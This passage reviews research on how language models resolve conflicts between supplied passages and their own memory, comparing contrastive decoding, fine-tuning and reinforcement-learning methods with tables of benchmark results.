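The method in *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checks a finished answer instead of predicting a conflict. It first samples an ordinary answer and keeps it if its words occur in the passage. Otherwise, it samples another answer without the passage to get the model's answer from memory. It then tries CAD, followed by a contrast with a prompt that tells the model to ignore the passage, and returns the first replacement that occurs in the passage. A "memory veto" rejects a replacement that repeats the answer from memory when the passage favours a different one.

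Lee, Park and Lim take another approach, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD). Removing the passage, as CAD does, usually also removes the instruction to use it. They separate the two by running the model on three prompts: the original, one with the opposite instruction, and one with a passage from another question. If L is a token's log probability under the original prompt, L(i) under the opposite instruction and L(p) under the other passage, then

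score = L + 1.0 × [L − L(i)] + 0.5 × [L − L(p)]

Replacing the passage lowered the probability of the model's answers far more than reversing the instruction did, but the effect of the instruction depended more on whether the passage conflicted with memory. When the researchers switched from altered to original passages, the effect of the instruction fell by 59% and the effect of the passage by 31%. A strong contrast with the opposite instruction therefore does less damage where the passage and memory agree, which explains the different strengths.

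The two papers report the same runs of the older methods, so their results are comparable. They cover six models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table also includes *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), which aims to avoid making answers worse where the context adds nothing. Scores are accuracy for multiple-choice questions and word overlap with the expected answer (F1) for the others. On false passages, the expected answer is the false one, so a higher score means the model repeated more false answers.

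| Method | Following false passages | Following true passages | Tokens processed, relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.0 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.2 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.2 |
| COIECD | 68.0 | 72.8 | 1.2 |
| No-Worse CAD | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.2 |
| FCD | 67.4 | 75.5 | 3.1 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.7 |

No-Worse CAD did almost no harm, but it also changed little. CAD and COIECD followed false passages more but did slightly worse on true ones. FCD and Accept-or-Repair followed both kinds of passage more than ordinary sampling did. Accept-or-Repair turned only four of the 24,639 initially correct answers about true passages into wrong ones. It helps on true passages because an answer that doesn't appear in a true passage is often wrong.

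The same check makes the model worse at resisting false passages. On NQ-Swap, it selected 99.5% of the initial answers that matched the original, unaltered passage for replacement. Three other methods, each selecting the same number of answers overall, caught only 54% to 55% of them: the model's confidence, its own review, and a separate model that checks whether the passage implies the answer. The paper treats the higher figure as an advantage because its goal is to follow the passage, but these were mostly true answers that the model had given despite reading a false passage. *Accept or Repair* warns that an answer supported by a passage may still be wrong, and Lee, Park and Lim advise checking passages from uncontrolled sources before using FCD.

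FCD did make the model more cautious when the passage contained no answer. The prompt asked for the reply "unknown" in that case, and the share of such replies rose from 44.1% to 50.0%.

### Decoding compared with other techniques

The CUB benchmark covers head pruning, decoding, prompting, fine-tuning and a "multi-agent" method, in which separate calls to the model judge whether a passage is relevant and whether an answer follows it. Hagström and colleagues tested two decoding methods, COIECD and adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD). ACD aims to ignore irrelevant text by using entropy to weight the predictions made with and without the passage.

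On short artificial prompts, COIECD made Pythia-6.9B change its answer in response to the context more often, and ACD made it do so less often. The unmodified model followed 56.5% of the false statements and kept its own answer after 91.5% of the irrelevant ones. COIECD changed these figures to 66.0% and 86.0%, and ACD changed them to 9.7% and 96.0%, so neither method improved both. On real questions with a correct passage, ACD lowered the same model's score from 52.7% to 43.8%.

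When Hagström and colleagues combined all three kinds of context, each technique's average gain across models was close to zero on the two more realistic datasets. The best compromise depended on whether it was worse to ignore a relevant passage or to be swayed by an irrelevant one. On real search questions, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B followed relevant passages most often (74.2%) but kept its own answer after only 46.3% of irrelevant ones. On the same two measures, the instruction-tuned version with ACD scored 67.7% and 57.4%, and a smaller Qwen model with the multi-agent method scored 59.1% and 73.3%.

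Some apparent gains came from a poor starting prompt. The default prompt for the artificial statements contained no instructions, and adding a suitable instruction raised scores on false statements to nearly 100%. A clear instruction may therefore work as well on such a test as an elaborate decoding method, with less computation.

When models using the multi-agent method assessed the relevance of single false statements, they often rejected them as irrelevant because they were wrong, even though the models had been told to ignore their own knowledge. CUB counts this as an error, but it shows that the models could sometimes use their memory to question a claim, which is useful if the goal is to judge which source is right. They did this less often with longer, more natural passages.

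### Correcting, resisting and agreeing

Jiang and colleagues place most of these methods in one family. Each multiplies a power of the prediction with the context by a power of the prediction without it:

weight = P₀^(1−τ) × P₁^τ

A τ of 0 gives the memory prediction and 1 gives ordinary decoding with the context. Values in between mix the two. CAD has τ = 1 + α, so it goes beyond ordinary decoding. The log odds change along a straight line:

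r(τ) = (1 − τ) × r₀ + τ × r₁

The answer switches where r is zero. In the Poland example this happens at τ = 1.05, so even very weak CAD is enough to produce "London". If ordinary decoding had already produced "London", the switch would lie between 0 and 1, and only a τ below 1 could restore "Warsaw". AdaCAD never sets τ below 1, so it cannot restore a correct answer from memory that the context has already displaced.

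To test both directions, Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench from 6,471 facts. They first asked each model about a fact in three phrasings without a context. The model counted as knowing the fact if it got all three right and as not knowing it if it got all three wrong, and the researchers excluded everything in between. They then tested three situations, with 400 questions for each:

- Correcting: the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right.
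- Resisting: the model's memory is right and the passage is wrong.
- Agreeing: both are right.

Their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), does attempt to judge which source is right. At each token, it compares the highest probability in the prediction with the context against the highest probability in the prediction without it. With s as the Jensen–Shannon divergence on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is

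τ = 1 + s if the model is more confident with the context, and 1 − s otherwise

In the Poland example, the highest probability is 0.55 with the context and 0.90 without it, so ARR moves toward memory. It sets τ to about 0.73, which gives "London" a probability of 20%, compared with 72% under AdaCAD and 98% under CAD. Jiang and colleagues found that comparing confidence this way distinguished correcting from resisting better than measuring disagreement did.

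The table gives the share of exactly correct answers. "Fixed mix" means τ = 0.75 for every token, which always shifts the output toward memory.

| Model | Decoding | Correcting | Resisting | Agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Ordinary | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama3-8B | CAD | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama3-8B | Fixed mix | 71% | 18% | 82% |
| Llama3-8B | ARR | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |
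| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 91.3% | 5.3% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | CAD | 70.5% | 0.3% | 25.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed mix | 66% | 16% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | ARR | 88.0% | 22.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAD | 25.8% | 0.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed mix | 73% | 4% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARR | 85.8% | 15.8% | 88.3% |

The models resisted almost as rarely with ordinary decoding as with CAD, so CAD could not have lowered the scores for resisting by much. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless present these near-zero scores as a failure of contrastive decoding. In the tests of correcting and agreeing, CAD was pushing toward passages that were right, so its low scores there probably come largely from its overlong and cut-off answers.

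The fixed mix is the more useful comparison for ARR. A uniform shift toward memory can raise resisting, but in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B it made correcting much worse. ARR beat the fixed mix on both correcting and resisting in all three models, so confidence carried some information about which source to follow.

That information is limited. ARR still failed to give the right answer in at least two thirds of the resisting cases. TriState-Bench also leaves out facts about which a model gives inconsistent answers, and the model's confidence would probably be less reliable on those. On ordinary questions with correct passages, ARR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but raised it from 39.2% to 44.9% on TriviaQA.

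A model can also be more confident in the wrong answer. A fluent false passage can make it more certain than its correct memory did, and ARR would then push the answer further toward the passage. If a model were sure that Argentina is still world champion, a short true sentence naming Spain as champion could leave it undecided, and ARR would return it to the outdated answer. Jiang and colleagues note that their rule does not model the reliability of a source. The rule can treat an official record differently from a joke thread only if the difference already affects the model's confidence.

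## Training models to follow, resist or judge the context

ARR and the other decoding methods apply rules that researchers wrote in advance. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples, so the model could learn to detect signs of error that those rules don't cover. Whether it does depends on how the examples are labeled. If the label is always the answer given in the context, the model can get a perfect score by following every context. If the label is always the true answer and some contexts are false, the model needs a cue that distinguishes the false ones, but the cue it finds may work only for the kind of false context in the training data.

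### Rewarding the context answer

Longpre and colleagues trained models on passages with substituted answers, always using the substitute as the label. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, also trained models against giving the true answer. They built ConFiQA, a set of 18,000 questions with false passages, from chains of facts about well-known subjects. In one item's passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, is the president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. The preferred response reasons from the passage to Komšić, and the rejected response reasons from the facts to Charles III.

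Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs with the loss

loss = −log σ(β × [log (P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log (P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

Here P is a response's probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is its probability under the original model. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can drift from the original. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the original model did.

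On questions that depend on one fact, the share of answers that followed the false passage rose from 24.0% to 74.3% in Qwen2-7B and from 35.8% to 69.7% in Llama3-8B. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone changed the share by less than 2 percentage points in each of the four models, so most of the effect came from training against the true response.

Every label agreed with a false passage, so training did not reward the model for learning cues to judge whether a passage is true. Bi and colleagues found no drop in performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Those questions normally come without passages, so the result does not show whether the trained models now accept a misconception when a web page states it.

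The gains also depend on the model. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Context-DPO raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the false answer from 49.0% to 76.7%, but left Qwen3-8B's rate at 64%. The paper's own method, ProbeRAG, uses a probe to find statements that conflict with the model's memory, then trains the model to attend more to them. With ProbeRAG, Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 91.7%.

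### Giving both answers

A model can avoid choosing between context and memory by giving an answer from each. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 models to do this. A training passage might replace Ukraine with Brazil and state that Brazil borders Belarus and Romania. The context label is then "Brazil" and the memory label is "Ukraine". When the passage is empty or about something else, the context label is "unanswerable" and the memory label is still "Ukraine".

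The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, gave the altered answer for 84.9% of altered passages, compared with 66.8% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on original passages was about the same (78.1% against 79.3%). It also recognised 99.5% of unrelated passages as containing no answer, but only 35.6% when trained without the altered passages.

On original passages, the model was probably copying its "memory answer" from the passage. Its memory and context answers were identical 93.6% of the time, but the context answer was correct only 78.1% of the time. In at least 15% of cases, therefore, the two answers were the same but did not match the reference. Two independent sources would rarely agree on so many such answers. On altered passages, the two answers were identical only 18.5% of the time.

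The model had therefore learned to treat altered passages differently from original ones. It may have checked each passage against its memory or noticed that a swapped name read awkwardly. Aharoni and colleagues used the same substitution procedure to make the training and test passages, so their results fit either explanation. Testing the model on false passages written from scratch would distinguish between the two.

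### Why instruction tuning can reduce the use of context

During ordinary instruction tuning, many models come to rely more on context at first, then less. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B by testing them throughout training on contexts that contradicted their memory. In Llama2-7B, reliance on context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the training data, and scores on standard benchmarks kept improving while reliance on context fell.

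The cause appears to be training examples in which the context is true but unnecessary. If a passage says that Einstein loved playing the violin and the question asks which instrument he played, the model can answer from memory. If the passage is about an unknown person named Emmy, the model has to get the answer from the passage. Early in training, the model does badly on questions like the one about Emmy, and these large errors dominate the updates, so it learns to attend to the passage. Once those errors shrink, the remaining improvement comes mostly from questions like the one about Einstein, where attending to the name "Einstein" also helps.

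Goyal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Leaving out a term for the relation, the score of an answer in their model is

score = attention to context × support from context + attention to subject × support from subject

For facts that the model already knows, the subject initially supports the right answer more strongly than the context does. Shifting attention to the subject therefore raises the score, and the model also shifts its attention this way when the context conflicts with its memory.

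Their experiments on real models support this account. Reliance on the context still fell when they removed training examples that mentioned countries or capitals and tested on capitals, so the model was not simply memorising more of the tested facts. It also fell when they trained only on examples with a context. When they instead removed the quarter of those examples that the model could answer most easily without the context, reliance barely fell.

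The shift toward memory therefore comes from training on correct contexts. The model has not learned to detect bad passages, because the training data contained none. The rise and fall in reliance on context may also help explain why Kim and colleagues saw instruction tuning increase this reliance in Pythia and Olmo, while Fouilhé and colleagues saw it increase in some model families and decrease in others. The result depends on the share of redundant examples and on when training stops.

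Adding false passages to the training data was only a partial remedy. When Goyal and colleagues added substituted passages equal to 10% of one dataset, the model followed false biographies more often, but it was no better at completing a famous quotation with an unusual word when asked to. Its accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test with true passages, fell from 76% to 62%. Longpre and colleagues had earlier found that accuracy on true news passages rose after similar training, so ordinary reading can improve or get worse.

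Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found that the markers separating a user's message from the reply in a chat also affect how much models use the context. Most of the open models they tested became worse at retrieving a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text after instruction tuning, but much of the loss disappeared when the researchers removed the markers. With the markers, the models gave less attention to the user's text. The researchers then added a special token to training questions that depended on the context. Using the same token later made the model attend more to the user's text, so an operator can choose when to apply it, as with a written instruction.

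### Training with more context

Models learn to rely on memory when trained with redundant passages, and on the context when trained with informative ones. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight of them were from the same field as the question. They then tested the models with documents that supported the right answer, documents that supported a wrong one, and no documents.

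More relevant documents in training raised accuracy with supporting documents. They generally lowered accuracy with conflicting documents and with none. A model that sees the information in its prompt has less need to store it, and measurements during training showed updates shifting from the MLP layers toward attention. Uzunoglu and colleagues express the idea as an inequality. Let I(k) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to reach a given error rate with a context of length k. Then

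I(m) ≤ I(k) whenever m > k

because a model with the longer context could always ignore the extra text. The inequality shows that the weights can hold less, and the experiments suggest that in practice they do.

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on the same kinds of instructions with and without supporting documents. Training with documents improved answers when a document was available but worsened them when none was. On questions with altered passages, where the altered answer counted as correct, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% after training with documents and 60.7% after training without them. Uzunoglu and colleagues scored answers to their conflicting documents against the truth, so greater reliance on the document counts as a gain in the first paper and a loss in theirs.

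Lee and colleagues got the best overall results by keeping both models and choosing between them according to whether the user had supplied a document. Without a document, the question goes to the model that is better at answering from memory. If there is a document, the question goes to the model more inclined to follow it, whether the document is true or false.

### Rewarding memory when the passage is wrong

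To resist false passages, a model needs training examples in which following the passage is a mistake. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents a method of this kind called Knowledgeable-R1. RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with the help of documents that a search system finds. The method adapts GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and gives each an advantage:

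advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward depends only on whether the answer matches the true one. Ordinary GRPO with passages has a limitation here, because a model that nearly always follows the passage rarely samples its memory answer and so rarely discovers that it would have earned a reward. Knowledgeable-R1 supplies that answer:

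1. It samples answers to the question alone and trains the model to answer well from memory.
2. It samples answers to the question with the passage.
3. It takes the answers from the first step and treats them as possible answers to the prompt with the passage, comparing their rewards with those from the second step.
4. If a memory answer comes out worse in this comparison, it multiplies the negative advantage by a factor β between 0.01 and 1.

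Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, whether they come from the context or from memory. Suppose four answers given with the false sentence about Poland say "London" and four from memory say "Warsaw". The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each "Warsaw" has an advantage of +1 and each "London" −1. Now suppose four answers given with a true sentence about Spain's World Cup win say "Spain" and four from memory say "Argentina". Each "Spain" has an advantage of +1 in this comparison, so the model still learns to accept corrections. But β = 0.01 shrinks the penalty for wrong answers from memory, so each "Argentina" gets −0.01 instead of −1.

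On ConFiQA, where half the training passages were right and half wrong, β fell to its minimum of 0.01 within eight steps. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions whose false passages contain several false facts, grouped by which source was right before training.

| Training | Both right | Only memory right | Only passage right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with passages | 93.2% | 46.5% | 72.2% | 10.4% |
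| Knowledgeable-R1 | 95.2% | 79.6% | 69.1% | 22.6% |

Knowledgeable-R1 gained 33 points where the model should resist a false passage and lost 3 where it should accept a correction. If we count every error on false passages as accepting the passage, the model's discrimination between false passages and corrections rises from about 0.5 to 1.3, much more than a uniform shift toward memory could explain.

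The last column shows that choosing better between sources cannot explain all of Knowledgeable-R1's lead over GRPO on wrong passages. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 37.3% in total on these passages and GRPO scored 19.7%. The original model knew the answer to only about 26% of the questions, and just over half of the 17.6-point difference comes from the other questions, where neither the passage nor the model's memory had been right. Knowledgeable-R1 may have learned new facts or better reasoning from the training on questions without passages, or it may have used true statements elsewhere in the passage.

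It is unclear which cue the model learned for rejecting a passage. ConFiQA's false passages are true ones edited to replace names with others of the same type. The false answer is often implausible, as with President Komšić, and the edit can clash with the surrounding text. The model could therefore have earned the reward by relying on its confidence in memory, the answer's plausibility or the passage's style. The paper reports that the method still beat GRPO on wrong passages when only 1% of the training passages were wrong, and presents this as proof that the model learned a real decision boundary. The result makes it unlikely that the model only learned how often passages are wrong. But the wrong 1% presumably contained the same kind of edit as the test passages, so any of these cues could have worked on both.

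The paper also tested models on two sets of questions that they had not trained on. Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.5% on the first set and 12.0% on the second, compared with 34.0% and 11.8% when trained with GRPO. Llama3.1-8B scored 4 points higher than with GRPO on the first set and 2 points lower on the second. The unhelpful paragraphs in these sets are mostly irrelevant, so the results give little evidence of how well the models resist false paragraphs from a new source.

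### Teaching a model to weigh its own confidence

Huang and colleagues aimed for a broader goal, situated faithfulness, which means giving the right answer whether the context is right or wrong. They compared two kinds of methods. In rule-based confidence reasoning, the model produces a memory answer and a context answer, and a fixed rule selects one. The best rule kept the memory answer if the model's confidence in it exceeded a threshold. In self-guided confidence reasoning, the model makes the choice. It either gives only a final answer after being told that the context may be wrong, or writes out both answers and reasons about which to trust.

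They also trained Llama-3-8B to reason better, using DPO on arguments that the model wrote itself. When its answer from memory was wrong, they gave it a correct passage and asked it to explain why the passage was right. That explanation became the preferred response. For the rejected response, they told the model, falsely, that the passage was wrong and its own answer was right, and had it argue for that. When the answer from memory was right, the argument for that answer was preferred and the argument for the passage was rejected. Both responses in a pair come from the same model and argue for a conclusion, so sounding careful is not enough to make a response preferred.

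The table averages accuracy over six sets of questions, with each question asked once with a true context and once with a false one. Without any context, Llama-3-8B answered 47.4% correctly and GPT-4o mini 59.0%. These figures are the most each model could score with false contexts if it judged sources perfectly, because it would ignore those contexts and answer from memory.

| Model | Method | True contexts | False contexts |
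|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary prompt | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Confidence threshold | 74.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Written reasoning | 79.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Written reasoning after DPO | 82.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary prompt | 93.3% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Confidence threshold | 81.4% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Warning only | 91.6% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Written reasoning | 87.1% | 51.9% |

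A warning was enough to make GPT-4o mini resist many false contexts, and it lowered the model's score with true contexts by less than 2 points. The model could already distinguish many false contexts from true ones but had not been using this ability. Llama-3-8B needed training, and after DPO its reasoning improved with both true and false contexts. Trusting all contexts more, or all of them less, would not have improved both.

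In one example, the question was which city Richard Daley governed as mayor for 21 years, and a false passage gave the answer as Philadelphia. Before training, Llama-3-8B recalled Daley's years in Chicago but accepted the passage because it gave specific details. After training, it rejected the passage as inconsistent with its memory.

The example suggests that the trained model relies less on style and more on memory. The training pairs encourage this. In each pair one source is right and the other is wrong, so a model could pick the preferred response just by judging how reliable its own answer is. Confidence is probably not the whole explanation, though. The trained model matched the threshold rule on false contexts and beat it by 8 points on true ones, so it either estimated its confidence better or also used something in the passage.

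Huang and colleagues did test a new kind of source. Most of their false contexts were true ones edited by GPT-4o, but one of the six sets used Reddit posts containing real human mistakes. On those posts, DPO raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B's written reasoning from 43.8% to 71.6%, and accuracy with true contexts also rose slightly. This is good evidence that the model did not depend on traces of machine editing. However, the posts are easier than a random sample of human errors because GPT-4o first flagged the claims as wrong or doubtful. Llama-3-8B could answer 76.7% of these questions without help. The paper also reports gains on datasets outside the training data.

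### Learning from persuasion in both directions

A claim in the context can also come from someone arguing for it. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) created training examples by having two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, argue about trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several replies under different instructions, which told a persuader to argue from logic, emotion or credibility and a listener to be receptive or resistant. The replies formed a tree of possible conversations up to four turns long.

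Each reply received a score:

score(reply) = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all replies directly below it

The score therefore rewards a reply that leads to correct answers later. If one model correctly names the singer as Shirley Bassey and the other proposes Paul McCartney, a reply that keeps Bassey scores higher because of the turns that follow. If the first model was wrong and the second right, the higher score goes to a reply that accepts the correction. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. Examples of resisting were more common than examples of accepting, so they discarded some to give both kinds equal weight. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind.

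The table shows two tests of Llama-3.1-70B. In the first, an adversary argued for false answers. In the second, a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" to every answer, correct or not.

| Training | Adopted a false claim | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
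| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Training the model only to accept made it adopt more false claims. Training it only to resist gave the best result on false claims, but made its first answers much worse in at least some of the three training runs, whose results varied widely. The resist-only models also rejected too many good arguments in a two-sided test, where half the arguments would correct a wrong answer and half would make a right answer wrong.

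On that test, a model that always kept its answer or always switched would score 50%. The three unmodified models averaged 48.9%, and balanced training raised the average to 63.9%. This is a moderate improvement. The trained models' average corresponds to a discrimination of about 0.7, if they wrongly kept and wrongly switched answers equally often.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that the balanced model switched answers when it gave the proposed answer a high probability and its current answer a low one. These probabilities mattered more than how confident the reply sounded or how uncertain the original model was. The balanced model therefore relied mainly on how plausible the answers were given its own memory. This would help it resist a confident false claim, but it would also give a surprising true claim a low probability.

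In debates between the 70B model and a weaker 8B one, balanced training on trivia raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% and nearly removed the effect of who spoke first. Similar benefits carried over to commonsense questions, but language models still supplied the arguments, and relying on plausibility could work in both settings.

### Balancing two kinds of conflict

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReCon* that when reinforcement learning mixes conflicts between documents with conflicts between the context and the model's memory, the model tends to get better at handling one kind and worse at the other. ReCon balances the two kinds of conflict, which is different from balancing right and wrong contexts.

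The imbalance follows from the formula for advantage. If a share p of the answers to a question earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average size of the advantages is

2 × √(p(1 − p))

This value is 1 when half the answers are right and 0 when all are right or all are wrong, so a kind of conflict on which the model always fails contributes nothing to the updates. ReCon tracks the average value for each kind of conflict. When one kind falls well behind the others, ReCon returns to questions of that kind on which every attempt failed. It picks a failed attempt that came close to the right answer or showed high uncertainty, and samples new continuations from a point where the model's uncertainty jumped.

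KCR is a method for handling conflicts between documents. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the ConflictBank benchmark, then tested it on ConflictBank and on RAMDocs, a benchmark with more varied sources of conflict. The scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Training | ConflictBank, between documents | ConflictBank, with memory | RAMDocs, between documents | RAMDocs, with memory |
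|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.4 | 74.2 | 57.2 | 49.2 |
| KCR | 82.2 | 74.6 | 59.4 | 46.1 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 56.6 | 52.3 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 58.0 |

Knowledgeable-R1 improved on GRPO in conflicts with memory but did worse when documents disagreed, perhaps because it tends to favour memory. Its 4-point gain on ConflictBank shrank to 3 points on RAMDocs. ReCon kept its full gain of about 9 points in conflicts with memory. That gain would probably not have transferred so well if the model had learned only to recognise how ConflictBank's false documents were written.

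ReCon gets the same reward for a right answer however it reaches it, so the reward does not determine which broader cue it learned. Ma and colleagues also report one score for each kind of conflict, without separating right passages from wrong ones. If most of the passages that contradict memory are false, a model could raise its score on them partly by favouring its memory.

### Separating the possible cues

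The new benchmarks, the Reddit posts and the change from trivia to common sense each make a narrow explanation less likely, but in all three, several cues still point to the same answer. A more decisive test would use cases where the cues point to different answers.

| Possible cue | Test | Result if the model depends on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its memory | True corrections of errors that the model makes confidently | It rejects the corrections |
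| Plausibility of the answer | False answers that the model finds as likely as the true ones | It accepts true and false answers equally often |
| Style of the passage | True and false passages that the same person wrote from scratch | It accepts true and false passages equally often |
| Quality of the evidence | The same claim, once from a source with a good record and once from a source with a poor one | It accepts the claim more often from the better source |

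ConFiQA and the six datasets of Huang and colleagues include correct passages about facts the model had wrong. In both papers, training preserved or improved the use of such passages overall. Neither paper reports separately on errors the model was sure of, which would be the hardest test for a model that relies on confidence. The analysis by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues comes closest to isolating plausibility.

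The main experiments on these training methods don't cover the last row. Their false contexts differ from the true ones in content, and often in how they were produced, but not in a known record of accuracy. Invented subjects, like those Schuster and colleagues used, would make the test even stricter, because the model also couldn't rely on memory or plausibility.

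## Deciding with a prior and separate evidence about each source

Training can teach a model to rely less on some false passages, but how much it should rely on passages depends on how often they are false. Pham and Tran argue that a method needs this share, the context prior π, as an input. They argue that any rule that ignores π does worse than it could in some deployments, and that measuring how far the context and the model's memory disagree does not help because it does not show which is right. Their system takes π from the user and collects separate evidence about the model's memory.

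### What a rule can score without knowing the prior

In this argument, a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. An answer that is right with probability q scores 2q − 1 on average, so a system should answer only when q is above one half.

Suppose a model's memory is right on 60% of questions, the context is right with probability π whether or not memory is right, and they never give the same wrong answer. The table gives the average score of three simple rules, multiplied by 100.

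| Rule | Right contexts | Wrong contexts | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the context | 100 | −100 | −80 | 0 | 80 |
| Use memory | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Answer only if they agree | 60 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 54 |

Each rule's score in a deployment is a weighted average of its scores on right and wrong contexts:

S(π) = π × S(right contexts) + (1 − π) × S(wrong contexts)

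Plotted against π, this is a straight line. Someone who knows π can choose the rule with the highest line, using memory up to π = 0.33, agreement up to about 0.71, and the context above that. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning it can only bend upward. Using memory is the best of these rules at π = 0.1 but is 60 points below the best at π = 0.9.

A rule can be fixed in this sense and still respond to each question, as the agreement rule does. ARR is another fixed decoding rule, which follows the more confident prediction. Jiang and colleagues found that, in the chat version of Llama2-13B, ARR gained 10.5 points when only memory was right and lost 17.8 when only the context was right. If we count just these two kinds of conflict, ARR improves accuracy only when the context is right in fewer than about 37% of these conflicts.

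Older work on classifiers makes a similar argument. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* shows that the best classifier can depend on how common each class is, and that a suitable hybrid of classifiers minimises expected cost however common each class is.

As the evidence improves, a fixed rule loses less and a prior becomes less important. In the example, a perfect judge would score 100 on right contexts. On wrong ones, it would answer from memory if memory was right and otherwise abstain, scoring 60. Knowing π could not improve these scores, but a prior is useful in practice because real evidence is weak.

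The straight line also depends on the assumption of label shift. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) defines this as a change in the share of each class between settings while the features within each class stay the same. Here, wrong contexts would have to be equally easy to recognise in every setting. That is doubtful, since a method may reject joke threads but accept forged official records. If the kind of error changes along with its frequency, π alone does not describe a deployment.

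### Why disagreement may not help

*AdaCAD* gives the context more weight when the predictions with and without it diverge more. Suppose that in conflicts the context is right 30% of the time and memory 60%, however large the divergence. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, answering from the context scores −0.4 on average and answering from memory scores 0.2. A rule that favors the context as the divergence grows therefore scores lower the more often it chooses the context, and the best rule ignores the divergence.

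This conclusion requires the divergence to be independent of which source is right. Even a symmetric divergence could fail this requirement, because large values could arise more often from one source's errors than from the other's. Testing this requires data in which the context changes while the question and the model's memory stay the same.

### One question with four contexts

Pham and Tran built such a benchmark, GRACE, from questions about facts in Wikidata. Each question comes with a small set of linked facts in four versions:

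- Right: the original facts, which lead to the correct answer.
- Missing: the same facts with one step toward the answer removed.
- Wrong: altered facts that lead to a false answer.
- Competing: the original facts and the altered ones together.

For example, the wrong version of a question about which award John Steinbeck received gives the Alabama Hall of Fame as the answer. The main tests used 675 questions, each in all four versions. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

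Mixing right and wrong versions of the contexts produces a deployment with any chosen π, so label shift holds by construction. The straight lines on GRACE therefore follow from arithmetic and do not support the theory. The data could, however, have contradicted the claim that no existing method does well on both right and wrong contexts.

The researchers ran thirteen methods, seven of which are in the table. The plain reader is an ordinary prompt that allows the model to use either source. USC samples several answers and selects the most consistent one. Astute RAG starts with what the model can write from memory, and GenRead does not use the supplied context. The last row is the researchers' own system, with π set to 0.25. Four of the methods, including the three decoding methods in the table, were run only on Llama.

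| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, right | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong | Qwen3.5-35B, right | Qwen3.5-35B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | −19.1 | 70.5 | −63.9 |
| USC | 61.8 | −35.6 | 71.6 | −56.9 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.3 | −41.3 | – | – |
| CAD | 60.3 | −45.5 | – | – |
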